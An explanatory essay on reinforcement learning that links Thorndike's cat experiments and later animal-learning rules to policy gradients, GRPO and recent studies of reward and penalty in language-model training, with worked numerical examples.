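# How reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and what gradual learning curves hide

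## Trial and error, reward and the learning curve

Reinforcement learning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. A learner tries different actions and comes to repeat the rewarded ones more often than the others. The term covers both a kind of animal learning that psychologists have studied in the laboratory since the 1890s and a family of algorithms that engineers use to train computer programs, including language models. Both fields usually record progress with a learning curve, a plot of performance against amount of practice. Performance usually improves slowly, and psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what the slowness means.

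### The puzzle boxes

The disagreement goes back to experiments on cats, dogs and chicks that Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist at Columbia University, published in 1898. *Animal intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) reprinted the 1898 monograph with two new essays on the laws of learning. Thorndike objected to relying on anecdotes. He complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody writes to a scientific magazine about it, but the one dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a story. The naturalist George Romanes had collected half a dozen reports of cats that opened latched doors, and had concluded that these cats understood something of how a door works. Thorndike built his own latched doors and watched from the beginning as cats learned to open them.

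Thorndike put a hungry cat in a barred wooden box, roughly 20 inches by 15 by 12, with food outside where the cat could see it, and timed how long the cat took to get out. In box A, the cat had to pull a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor. A string ran from the loop over a pulley to the bolt, and once the bolt moved, a weight pulled the door open. Box C had a wooden button to turn. Box G had an ordinary thumb latch, which the cat had to press while pushing the door, since otherwise the bar dropped back into place. Box K required three separate acts. Box Z had no mechanism for the cat to work. Thorndike opened it whenever the cat licked itself or, for other cats, scratched itself. Cats learned to get out of this box too, although they could not have worked out why licking or scratching would open it.

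The twelve cats were between three and nineteen months old. At first, nearly all of them clawed, bit and squeezed at every opening for minutes on end, until some movement happened to work the mechanism. The cat then got out, ate, and went back in for another trial.

Cat 12, a kitten of four to six months, had 24 trials in box A. It escaped in 160, 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds on the first six (average 64), 20, 30, 22, 11, 15 and 20 on the next six (average 20), 12, 10, 14, 10, 8 and 8 on the six after that (average 10), and 5, 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7 on the last six (average 7). The average fell with each set of six, but on eight of the 23 trials after the first, the cat was slower than on the trial before. The largest drop, 130 seconds, came between the first and second trials, and the time rose by 60 seconds on the third. Thorndike attributed such jumps to luck, reasoning that the first few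 successes may all be accidents and that chance decides whether an accident comes early or late in a trial. He therefore relied on the general slope and ignored the jumps.

The thumb latch gave messier results. Of eight cats, five got out at least once, but only three learned to work the latch. Cat 1 failed on its first trial, then escaped after 9 minutes 30 seconds, 1 minute 40 seconds and 50 seconds. Despite this apparent progress, it took 15 minutes on the fifth trial. After that it escaped only twice more, and on its last trial it was still in the box after an hour. Cat 6 got out eleven times, once in 1 minute 45 seconds, but failed its last three trials.

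### The law of effect

Thorndike's explanation in the monograph was that pleasure stamps in the successful impulse and the unsuccessful ones die out. By 1911 he had turned this into a general law, the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become, other things being equal, "more firmly connected with the situation", and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection and makes the response less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

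He defined both words by behaviour. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal "does nothing to avoid" and often acts to reach and keep. An annoying one is one that it commonly avoids and abandons. If "satisfying" meant only "whatever strengthens the response", the law would be true by definition. With his definitions, an observer can find out that a hungry cat seeks fish before finding out whether fish strengthens the responses that lead to it.

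Under a second law, the law of exercise, repetition alone also strengthens a connection. Thorndike claimed that the two laws together account for all learning, including human reasoning. On this theory, the learner acquires only a bond between a situation and a response. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst describes it, an automatic, mechanical process makes the animal feel like making a certain movement in the box, but does not lead it to expect food there.

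### From a slow curve to no insight

Thorndike thought the curves themselves settled whether his animals reasoned. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An animal that understood how its act opened the door would do the act at once on every later trial, so its escape time would drop suddenly and stay down.
2. Among scores of curves for complicated acts, none shows such a drop.
3. Therefore the animals did not understand what they were doing.

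He qualified the first step. If an act is very simple and obvious, an animal may learn it from a single success, and the curve may fall steeply without any reasoning. Cats came close to this with the lever in box I and with a string they could reach by poking a paw out between the bars. A sudden drop is therefore evidence of insight only when the act is complex. He also used evidence besides the curves. In his judgement, cats did not learn from watching another cat escape, and guiding a cat's paw through the movement did not teach it either.

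The three steps support only the conclusion that the cats did not reason their way out. Thorndike went further and took the slope to show "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain". That interpretation also assumes that escape time tracks how far the learning has gone. He wrote that the measure works "provided the animal surely wants to get out at once", and he kept his cats extremely hungry so that they would.

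The cats that gave him his best evidence fit this condition badly. Cats 1 and 6 had escaped many times and then failed, which he took as proof that they had never inferred anything. Yet he also attributed the failures to weariness and reported that both cats finally stopped trying. Failing to escape in an hour is poor evidence about what a cat knows of the latch if the cat has stopped trying.

The question from here on is whether a gradual curve shows that learning was gradual, and whether it shows that the learner had no insight. Asking this about both cats and computer programs requires a common vocabulary.

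### The terms

A simple example is a program in a maze with two junctions. At each junction it can turn left or right. Turning right at the first leads to the second, where turning left leads to the exit. A wrong turn at either junction leads to a dead end and ends the run.

| Term | Meaning | Cat in box A | Program in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Whatever acts and receives reward | The cat | The program |
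| Situation | What the agent faces when it acts (computer scientists say "state") | The inside of the box | The junction it stands at |
| Action | Anything the agent can do there | Biting a bar, pulling the loop | Turning left or right |
| Reward | The score received at one moment | Food after escape | 1 at the exit, 0 elsewhere |
| Episode | One attempt, from start to finish | One trial | One run |

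A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and learning from reward means changing this rule. Before training, the program might turn left or right with probability ½ each at both junctions, so it would reach the exit on one run in four.

The *return* is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards often counting for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards after the first, second and third actions, the return is

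G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a run that reaches the exit on its second move has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A run into a dead end has a return of 0.

The *value* of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy. For the untrained program, the second junction has a value of ½, because half of its turns there lead straight to the reward. The first junction has a value of ¼ × 0.9, or 0.225. If training raises the probability of the correct turn to 0.9 at both junctions, their values rise to about 0.73 for the first and 0.9 for the second, even though the maze has not changed.

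*Exploration* means trying actions other than the ones that currently look best. Reward can strengthen only what the agent does, so a program that always turned left at the first junction would never find the exit and have nothing to learn from. Thorndike had the same problem. Two of his three dogs were so inactive that they never pressed the thumb latch, and two of the cats struggled so little that he had to let them out and feed them a few times before they would try.

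A *learning curve* can show one learner (an individual curve) or an average over many (a group curve). Cat 12's 24 times form an individual curve. A single run through the maze either reaches the exit or does not, so the program's curve is smooth only when averaged over many runs or many copies of the program. A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which measured performance does not change.

The last two terms are *acquisition*, which is coming to know something, and *expression*, which is showing it in behaviour. A learning curve does not distinguish them. Suppose the program has learned both correct turns, but its designer makes it choose at random on half its moves, a common way of forcing exploration. It now turns correctly three times in four at each junction and reaches the exit on about 56% of runs. When the designer switches off the random moves, it succeeds every time. The curve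 rises from 56% to 100%, although the program has learned nothing new. Knowledge that an agent has acquired but does not express under the conditions of measurement is *latent knowledge*. For example, a well-fed cat has latent knowledge if it knows about the loop but goes to sleep in the box.

### Neural networks and language models as policies

A policy for a maze with two junctions fits in a small table. A video game or a conversation has far too many situations to list, so engineers use a neural network instead. A network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a numerical description of the situation and outputs a score for each possible action. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2 for right and 0 for left give probabilities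 of 88% and 12%. If training raises the score for right to 3, the probability of turning right becomes 95%.

In a table, the entry for one junction can change without affecting the rest, but a network uses the same weights in every situation. A weight change caused by reward in one situation can therefore alter the agent's behaviour in others, including some it has never met.

A language model is a network of this kind. Its situation is the text so far, and its actions are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It picks a token and adds it to the text, and the longer text is its next situation. An episode is a whole answer, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore already a policy before it receives any reward.

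It gets that first policy from *pretraining*, which is training on a very large body of existing text. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If a sentence about France continues with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6; at a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. The text supplies the correct token at every step, and the model does not learn from text it generates itself. The result is a *base model*, a model that has been trained on text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

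In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself. Suppose it writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem, and two are correct. A checking program gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely. The reward is typically one number for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, so it doesn't show which step went wrong or what a better answer would have looked like. If the model never produces a correct answer, every reward is 0 and the algorithm has no successful answers to reinforce.

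Pretraining is closer to imitation, which Thorndike thought his cats could not do, while reinforcement learning is closer to his puzzle box, where success selects from movements the animal already makes. The cats, too, started with some behaviour. They had inherited ways of struggling, and a cat that had learned to claw its way out of one box clawed more readily in the next. A language model has a far larger stock of behaviour before its first reward, so it is harder to tell how much of its later behaviour it learned from reward.

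### Three accounts of the slow curve

Three views of learning from reward give different accounts of a record like cat 12's.

- **Small-step strengthening:** each reward makes the action before it a little more probable, so the gradual curve is a fair picture of gradual learning, as Thorndike held (though he later revised his law), as the psychologist Clark Hull held after him, and as most reinforcement learning algorithms work.
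- **Sudden steps:** an individual goes from not knowing to knowing in one jump or a few, and the smoothness comes from averaging or from chance, a view associated with Wolfgang Köhler, who watched apes solve problems, and later with Karl Lashley and Randy Gallistel.
- **Learning separate from performance:** an agent can acquire knowledge without reward, and reward mainly governs whether it uses what it knows, as Edward Tolman argued from rats in mazes and as some researchers now argue about language models.

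## The view that reward strengthens actions in small steps

Under Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens a connection, but the law does not specify by how much. In the 1950s psychologists began to write rules that specify the amount, and computer scientists later derived similar rules for neural networks. Researchers can use such a rule to calculate the learning curve that small steps should produce and compare it with a real one.

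### The linear rule

*A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (Bush and Mosteller, 1953) described a learner that takes one of two actions on every trial. Each possible outcome, such as food or no food, changes the probabilities of the two actions by a fixed linear formula. The new probabilities depend only on the old ones, the action just taken and its outcome, as *On Stochastic Learning Theory* (Flood, 1952) explained. The learner doesn't need to remember individual trials or know why the action worked.

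If the agent takes an action that has probability p and receives a reward, the rule is

p becomes p + a(1 − p)

where a, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − p is the gap between the current probability and certainty, so every reward closes the same fraction of whatever gap remains. With a = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.1, the first reward lifts p to 0.19. After ten rewards p is about 0.69, after twenty 0.89 and after thirty 0.96. Plotted against the number of rewards, the curve is steepest at the start and then flattens.

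The rule fits the results for cat 12, a kitten, quite well. Each trial lasted until the cat escaped, so each ended with exactly one reward for the right movement. Suppose the cat made one movement every five seconds, the probability p of the right movement started at 0.03, and a was 0.05. The expected escape time on any trial is then 5/p seconds. For the four sets of six trials, the rule gives averages of 57, 14, 9 and 8 seconds, and the cat's averages were 64, 20, 10 and 7. The rule also allows for the jumps in the record. When p is small, the standard deviation of the escape time is almost as large as the expected time, so a rise of 60 seconds on the third trial is not very surprising.

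The good fit to the averages doesn't establish that the steps were small. A model with three adjustable parameters can match almost any four falling averages, and a learner that jumps from ignorance to knowledge at a random moment can produce the same curve on average.

Bush and Mosteller applied their model to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people learning words or choosing between two options. Much of the model's appeal is that one short formula with adjustable rates covered all of these.

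### Following the gradient

The linear rule suits a learner that keeps a short list of probabilities. A neural network has weights instead, and training it requires a rule for which way to move each one. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) provided a general rule, which started the family of algorithms now called policy gradients. These raise the probability of an action in proportion to how much better than usual the result was.

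The simplest case has two actions and one weight, θ (theta). The probability of the right action is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This function is the sigmoid. The softmax reduces to it when there are only two actions and θ is the difference between their scores. A θ of 0 gives a probability of ½, −4.6 gives 0.01, and 4.6 gives 0.99.

1. Let the right action bring an average reward of R₁ and the wrong one R₀. The agent's expected reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. A small increase in θ raises p at the rate p(1 − p), so it raises the expected reward at the rate p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀). This rate is the gradient, and an agent that wants more reward should move θ in the direction of its sign.
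2. The agent cannot calculate the gradient, because it does not know R₁ or R₀. It sees only the action it took and the reward r that followed.
3. It does know how θ affects its own choices. Let y be 1 if it took the right action and 0 if it took the wrong one. The logarithm of the probability of the action it took changes with θ at the rate 1 − p in the first case and −p in the second, which is y − p in both.
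4. Multiply this by the reward, to get r(y − p). The right action occurs with probability p and the wrong one with probability 1 − p, so the average of this product is pR₁(1 − p) − (1 − p)R₀p. That equals p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀), the gradient from step 1.

The learning rule is therefore

θ becomes θ + a·r·(y − p)

A single update may lower the expected reward because it is based on one trial, but the average update is in a direction that raises it. Williams proved the same for networks with any number of weights, as long as their outputs are partly random. He called the method REINFORCE, an acronym for the parts of its formula. The agent follows the gradient of expected reward without estimating it, so it needs no model of its surroundings.

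Williams also showed that one version of the psychologists' rule is a special case. If the agent adjusts p directly rather than through θ, with a step size proportional to p(1 − p), the update becomes a·r·(y − p). A reward of 1 for the right action makes this a(1 − p), which is the linear rule, and a reward of 0 leaves p unchanged.

### A long plateau and a fast rise

A policy gradient takes small steps in θ, and small steps in θ can look quite different in p. Suppose the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent then learns only from trials on which it takes the right action, and each of these raises θ by a(1 − p). Such trials come up with probability p, so θ rises by ap(1 − p) per trial on average. Each unit of θ changes p by about p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the expected change in p per trial:

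about a·p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, learning is slow because the agent rarely takes the right action, and when it does, the change in θ hardly moves p. With a = 0.1, one reward at p = 0.01 raises p only to 0.011. The linear rule with the same learning rate would raise it to 0.109.

Adding up the expected changes gives the time that each part of the climb takes.

| Rise in p (a = 0.1) | Expected trials | Rewards on the way |
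|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | about 10,000 | about 48 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | about 950 | about 25 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | about 270 | about 133 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | about 950 | about 924 |

An agent that starts at 1% needs about 510 trials to reach 2%, a change too small to notice on a plot. It later goes from 10% to 90% in roughly half as many trials, then flattens out again near the top. Its learning curve has a long plateau and a fast rise, even though the learning rule never changed and no update was large. A different learning rate stretches or squeezes the whole curve, but the plateau's length relative to the rise depends only on where the agent starts.

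These figures describe the expected path, and single runs vary around it. Most of the variation comes from how long the early rewards take to arrive. At p = 0.01 the first reward takes 100 trials on average, but about one run in ten gets it within the first ten trials, and about one in twenty has had none after 300. The number of trials needed to go from 0.01 to 0.1 has a standard deviation of roughly 230, so a run that took 750 or 1,200 would not be unusual.

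The example shows that a small-step rule can produce a sudden rise after a long flat stretch, so such a rise is not an argument against small steps. It also weakens Thorndike's argument from the absence of a sudden drop. If blind strengthening can produce both abrupt and gradual curves, the shape of a curve is poor evidence for either side.

### Actions the agent never tries

If p, the probability of taking the right action, is 0, the expected change is also 0, so the agent has to explore. At p = 0.001 the agent is only slightly better off, because it takes the right action on average once in a thousand trials.

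In REINFORCE, exploration comes from the randomness of the policy. Williams mentions two alternatives. The agent can search systematically through the actions, or it can start with estimates that are too optimistic and always choose the action that currently looks best. In the second case, each action the agent tries earns less reward than estimated, so the estimate for that action falls and an untried action looks better.

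A cruder method is to force random choices, as in the maze example. If this agent picks at random on one trial in ten, it takes the right action at least 5% of the time, whatever its policy. Suppose each reward still raises θ by a(1 − p). The expected time for p to rise from 0.01 to 0.1 then falls from about 950 trials to about 310, and the time from 0.001 to 0.1 falls from 10,000 to about 740. This departs from the exact policy gradient because the update treats forced choices the same as the agent's own. The agent also keeps making the wrong choice on 5% of trials for as long as the forced choices continue.

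An agent can also learn how much to explore. Williams describes a unit that picks a number from a bell curve and adjusts both the centre and the width of the curve. If a number far from the centre brings a better result than usual, the curve widens, which broadens the search. If the better result came from a number close to the centre, the curve narrows. Another approach is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The bonus helps because a policy gradient tends to reduce exploration as it makes one action nearly certain and the others very unlikely.

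### Baselines and advantages

Now suppose the wrong action also brings food, but less than the right one. Under the rules above, every reward strengthens whatever the agent just did, including the wrong action. Each time the agent chooses that action, it becomes more likely to choose it again, so a few early wrong choices can lead the agent to settle on the wrong action for good.

How likely this is depends on the learning rate. Under the linear rule, with both actions starting at ½, the agent has about a 0.3% chance of never trying the better action if each reward for the worse one closes a tenth of the gap. If each reward closes half the gap, the chance is 29%. Norman (1968), in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*, showed for a family of such models that the final probability of the less favourable response is small when the learning rates are small. This is a practical reason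 to use small steps, since an agent that takes large ones can commit to an action on very little evidence.

The standard remedy is to compare each reward with a *baseline*, b, and learn from the difference:

θ becomes θ + a(r − b)(y − p)

If b lies between the two rewards, taking the better action makes it more likely, because it earns more than b, and taking the worse action makes it less likely, because it earns less. Every update therefore favors the better action. A running average of recent rewards is an obvious choice for b. The difference between an action's return and the average return in that situation is its *advantage*.

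Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. The baseline adds −ab(y − p), and y − p averages to zero because y is 1 exactly a fraction p of the time. Williams proved this for any baseline that does not depend on the action taken. A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and p = ½, θ rises by a/2 after a right action and stays the same after a wrong one if there is no baseline. With b = ½, it rises by a/4 after either action, so the average is the same but the update no longer depends on which action the agent happened to take.

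The baseline therefore does not shorten the expected plateau either, because θ still rises by ap(1 − p) per trial on average. The theory gives no single best baseline, but Williams reports that an adaptive one can greatly speed up learning in simulations.

### GRPO

Most reinforcement learning that trains language models to reason uses verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the model's answers. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO avoids training this network by having the model answer the same question several times and using the average score as the baseline.

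If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

In the earlier example, two of the eight answers were correct, so the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the two correct answers together carry as much weight as the six wrong ones.

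| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a good step in a wrong answer counts against the model. The algorithm then changes the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over all tokens and answers, which Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*:

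min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ] − β·KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. GRPO is a policy gradient method that explicitly limits the size of each step, using the clip function to hold ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.10 is pushed no higher than about 0.12 by this term if the answer is correct, and no lower than about 0.08 if it is wrong. The last term, with strength β, penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

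Dividing by the standard deviation helps with rare successes. It raises the advantage of a single correct answer among eight from 0.875 to 2.65, which makes the plateau about three times shorter but does not remove it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups, and those groups contain no differences in reward to learn from. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a manual based on the author's own failed and successful runs, has one chapter on this "cold-start" problem and another on partial credit.

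The starting probability and the learning rate fix the whole expected curve in the one-weight example, but not for a language model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two saved copies of the language model OLMo from different points in its pretraining. Both solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The same small-step rule can produce very different curves for networks that start with the same score, because an update for one answer changes weights that affect many others.

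### Success and failure as teaching signals

According to Thorndike's 1911 law, discomfort weakens an action just as satisfaction strengthens it. In the early 1930s he dropped the claim about discomfort. In his vocabulary experiments, people guessed the meaning of unfamiliar words from several options and heard "right" or "wrong" after each guess. They tended to repeat the choices called right, but Thorndike found that "wrong" did little to weaken a choice. He concluded that punishment works indirectly at best, by getting the learner to try something else.

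The policy gradient with two actions has no such asymmetry. If success earns +1 and failure −1, each success raises θ by a(1 − p) and each failure raises it by ap, where p is the probability of success. Successes occur with probability p and failures with probability 1 − p, so both contribute ap(1 − p) per trial on average. Early on, failures are common but nearly uninformative, and the larger step from each success exactly offsets how rarely successes occur.

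Agents learn more from failure under other rules. Williams compares REINFORCE with the reward-penalty rule of Andrew Barto and colleagues, which treats a failure as weak evidence that the other action was right. If that evidence has a tenth of the weight of a success, raising the probability of the right action from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 190 trials instead of 950. But the inference is safe only when there are two actions. With five options, a success identifies the right one, but a failure raises the chance of each remaining option only from one in five to one in four. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so it probably learns very little from a signal that an answer was wrong.

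Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found otherwise. By negative reinforcement they mean penalising wrong answers, which psychologists would call punishment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a checker scored them +1 or −1. One copy learned only from its correct answers, another only from its wrong ones, and others from both, using PPO or GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each copy solved on one attempt (pass@1) and at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). AIME 2025 is a competition with harder problems.

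| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

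On MATH, training with penalties alone raised the model's first-attempt accuracy from 63.2% to 75.7%, within a point of PPO and GRPO, although no update directly strengthened a correct answer. Learning from correct answers alone did nearly as well on the first attempt, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 96.9% to 91.2%. The AIME results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence, because the test has only 30 problems and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. On a second model, Qwen3-4B, first-attempt accuracy on MATH was 94.0% with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO, while learning from correct answers alone brought no improvement.

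This happens because the probability lost by a failed choice goes mostly to the likelier alternatives. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, picks the first, and ends up with a wrong answer. The softmax version of the update lowers the first token's score by 0.4 units and raises the other two by 0.3 and 0.1. A success raises the score of the chosen token and lowers all the others, including any that lead to a correct answer by another route. Repeated successes therefore narrow the model's output, and Zhu and colleagues measured a rapid fall in entropy under training on correct answers alone.

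Penalties work because pretraining has already ranked the alternatives. A model that spread its probability evenly over thousands of tokens would gain almost nothing from a penalty on one of them. Zhu and colleagues say that penalties refine the model's existing knowledge. They also report two limits. Nearly all their evidence comes from Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics, and performance declined when training on wrong answers alone went on for hundreds of steps.

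Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found the result less general. On a mathematical Qwen model much like the one above, penalties alone did about as well as full training over 32 attempts. A model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's outputs got worse when trained on either kind of answer alone. On the general-purpose Qwen3-8B-Base, learning from correct answers alone led the model to guess without working anything out. Learning from wrong answers alone brought no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones.

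Thorndike's revised law therefore does not hold for language models, but neither does the opposite claim that learners gain more from failure than from success. The best mixtures in both studies included correct answers but gave more weight to failures. Zhu and colleagues cut the weight of correct answers to a tenth, and their mixture did not show the late decline. Tang and colleagues got their best results on new problems with a ratio of one to two between correct and wrong answers. In their experiments, more weight on correct answers made training scores rise faster and answers less varied, while more weight on wrong answers had the opposite effects.

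Penalizing every wrong answer equally may also be too crude. The update for a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident in it, which protects ordinary grammar in wrong answers but also protects confident mistakes. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, argue that such mistakes persist and crowd out better attempts, and they propose larger penalties for wrong answers that training has made more likely. *ResRL* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that penalties also fall on correct material. A wrong solution with one slip in its last line may share every other line with a correct solution, and a single score for the whole answer lowers the probability of all its lines.

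## How credit for a reward is assigned

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, although some matter far more than others. Any learner that receives a reward after many actions or cues has to work out which of them led to it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called this the problem of *credit assignment* in 1961. A chess program, for example, makes a vast number of internal decisions in a game, and its only feedback is whether it won. It could split the credit equally among those decisions, but that works well only if each one contributes to the result independently of the others.

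An early program that tried to write other programs assigned credit to individual instructions. Each attempt was a list of 64 instructions for a very simple task, such as combining two bits. After a success, the learner made each of the 64 instructions more likely to appear in the same position again. It solved a few problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than blind guessing should have taken. Crediting instructions one at a time was of little use because an instruction that helps in one program may be useless in another.

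### Which cue predicted the outcome

Assigning credit is simplest when the animal only has to learn which cue matters. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes experiments on hungry rats trained to press a bar for food. While the rats were pressing, Kamin turned on a noise, a light or both for three minutes, then gave a half-second electric shock regardless of what the rat was doing. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the cue.

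Three of his groups had the following training, in which every cue ended with a shock. Kamin then tested them with the light alone.

| First phase | Second phase | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| None | Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |

The first two groups had both seen the light followed by a shock eight times. Rats with no earlier training feared the light, but rats that had already learned that the noise predicted shock treated it much like rats that had never seen it paired with shock. This effect is called *blocking*, and a rule that strengthens every cue present before an outcome cannot explain it.

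Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 that can. Each cue has a strength V, which is how much of the outcome the animal predicts from that cue. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by the same formula:

V becomes V + a(R − total V of all the cues present)

Here R is the size of the outcome and a is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*. It resembles the difference between reward and baseline in a policy gradient, except that the cues share one prediction.

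With R = 1 and a = 0.3, sixteen trials with the noise alone raise its strength to 0.997. When the light is added, the error is only 0.003, so the light gains 0.001 on the first trial and about 0.002 over all eight. If the outcome were fully predicted, the error would be zero and nothing would be learned. For rats that start with both cues, the first error is 1, so the noise and light each gain 0.3 on that trial, and both end up at about 0.50.

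The rule also explains how to undo blocking. When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps as he added the light to the noise, the ratio for the light fell to 0.14. The stronger shock alone was not enough, since rats that received 4 milliamps from the beginning still had a ratio of 0.36. Blocking was also only partial if he stopped the noise training early, as the rule predicts when some error remains.

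Kamin first thought that the noise held the rats' attention so firmly that they never noticed the light. He gave up this idea after looking at 153 rats on the trial when the light first appeared. Their median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 before they could know how the trial would end, so they had noticed a change. He then suggested that an animal learns only when an outcome surprises it, and that the surprise makes it look back over what has just happened. In one experiment he gave the rats an unexpected second shock five seconds after the usual one, and they learned about the light. The second shock did not speed up learning in new rats that received it from the start, so it was not simply acting as a stronger shock. But Kamin could not tell whether it made the rats think back to the last light or pay more attention to the next one.

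### Passing credit back through time

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one moment. It has no way to credit an early action for a reward that comes several steps later. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto dealt with this by letting the value of one situation serve as the lesson for the situation before it. In their *temporal-difference learning*, the agent updates its estimate after every step:

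V(now) becomes V(now) + a[r + γV(next) − V(now)]

The error in brackets compares what the agent expected with the reward it received plus what it now expects. So a step with no reward can still produce an error if it leads somewhere better or worse than the agent expected.

One example is a chain of four situations in which the agent always moves forward and gets a reward of 1 when it leaves the last one. All the values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting.

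| After episode | First situation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the first episode, only the last step turns out differently from what the agent predicted, and the fourth situation's value rises from 0 to 0.5, halfway to 1. In the second episode, the agent steps from the third situation into the fourth, which it now values at 0.5, so the third situation's value rises to 0.25. Credit moves back one situation per episode, so the first situation's value stays at 0 for three episodes and reaches 0.0625 in the fourth. By then, the last situation's value is 0.94.

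This delay affects behaviour. Suppose a trainer leads the agent along the chain and, after each run, lets it choose at the first situation between the chain and a side door worth 0.4. After six runs the agent values the chain at 0.34, so it takes the door. The seventh run raises that value to 0.5, and the agent switches to the chain. An observer who recorded only the choices would see the agent take the door six times and then switch, although its values had changed on every run.

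An *eligibility trace* speeds this up. The agent keeps a number for each situation, sets it to 1 on a visit, and multiplies it by a factor λ (lambda) at every later step, and also by γ if there is discounting. Each error then changes every value in proportion to its trace. With λ = ½, the traces at the end of the first episode are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the first situation's value already rises to 0.0625 in that episode. With λ = 1, all four values rise to 0.5 in the first episode. With λ = 0, the values are the same as in the table above.

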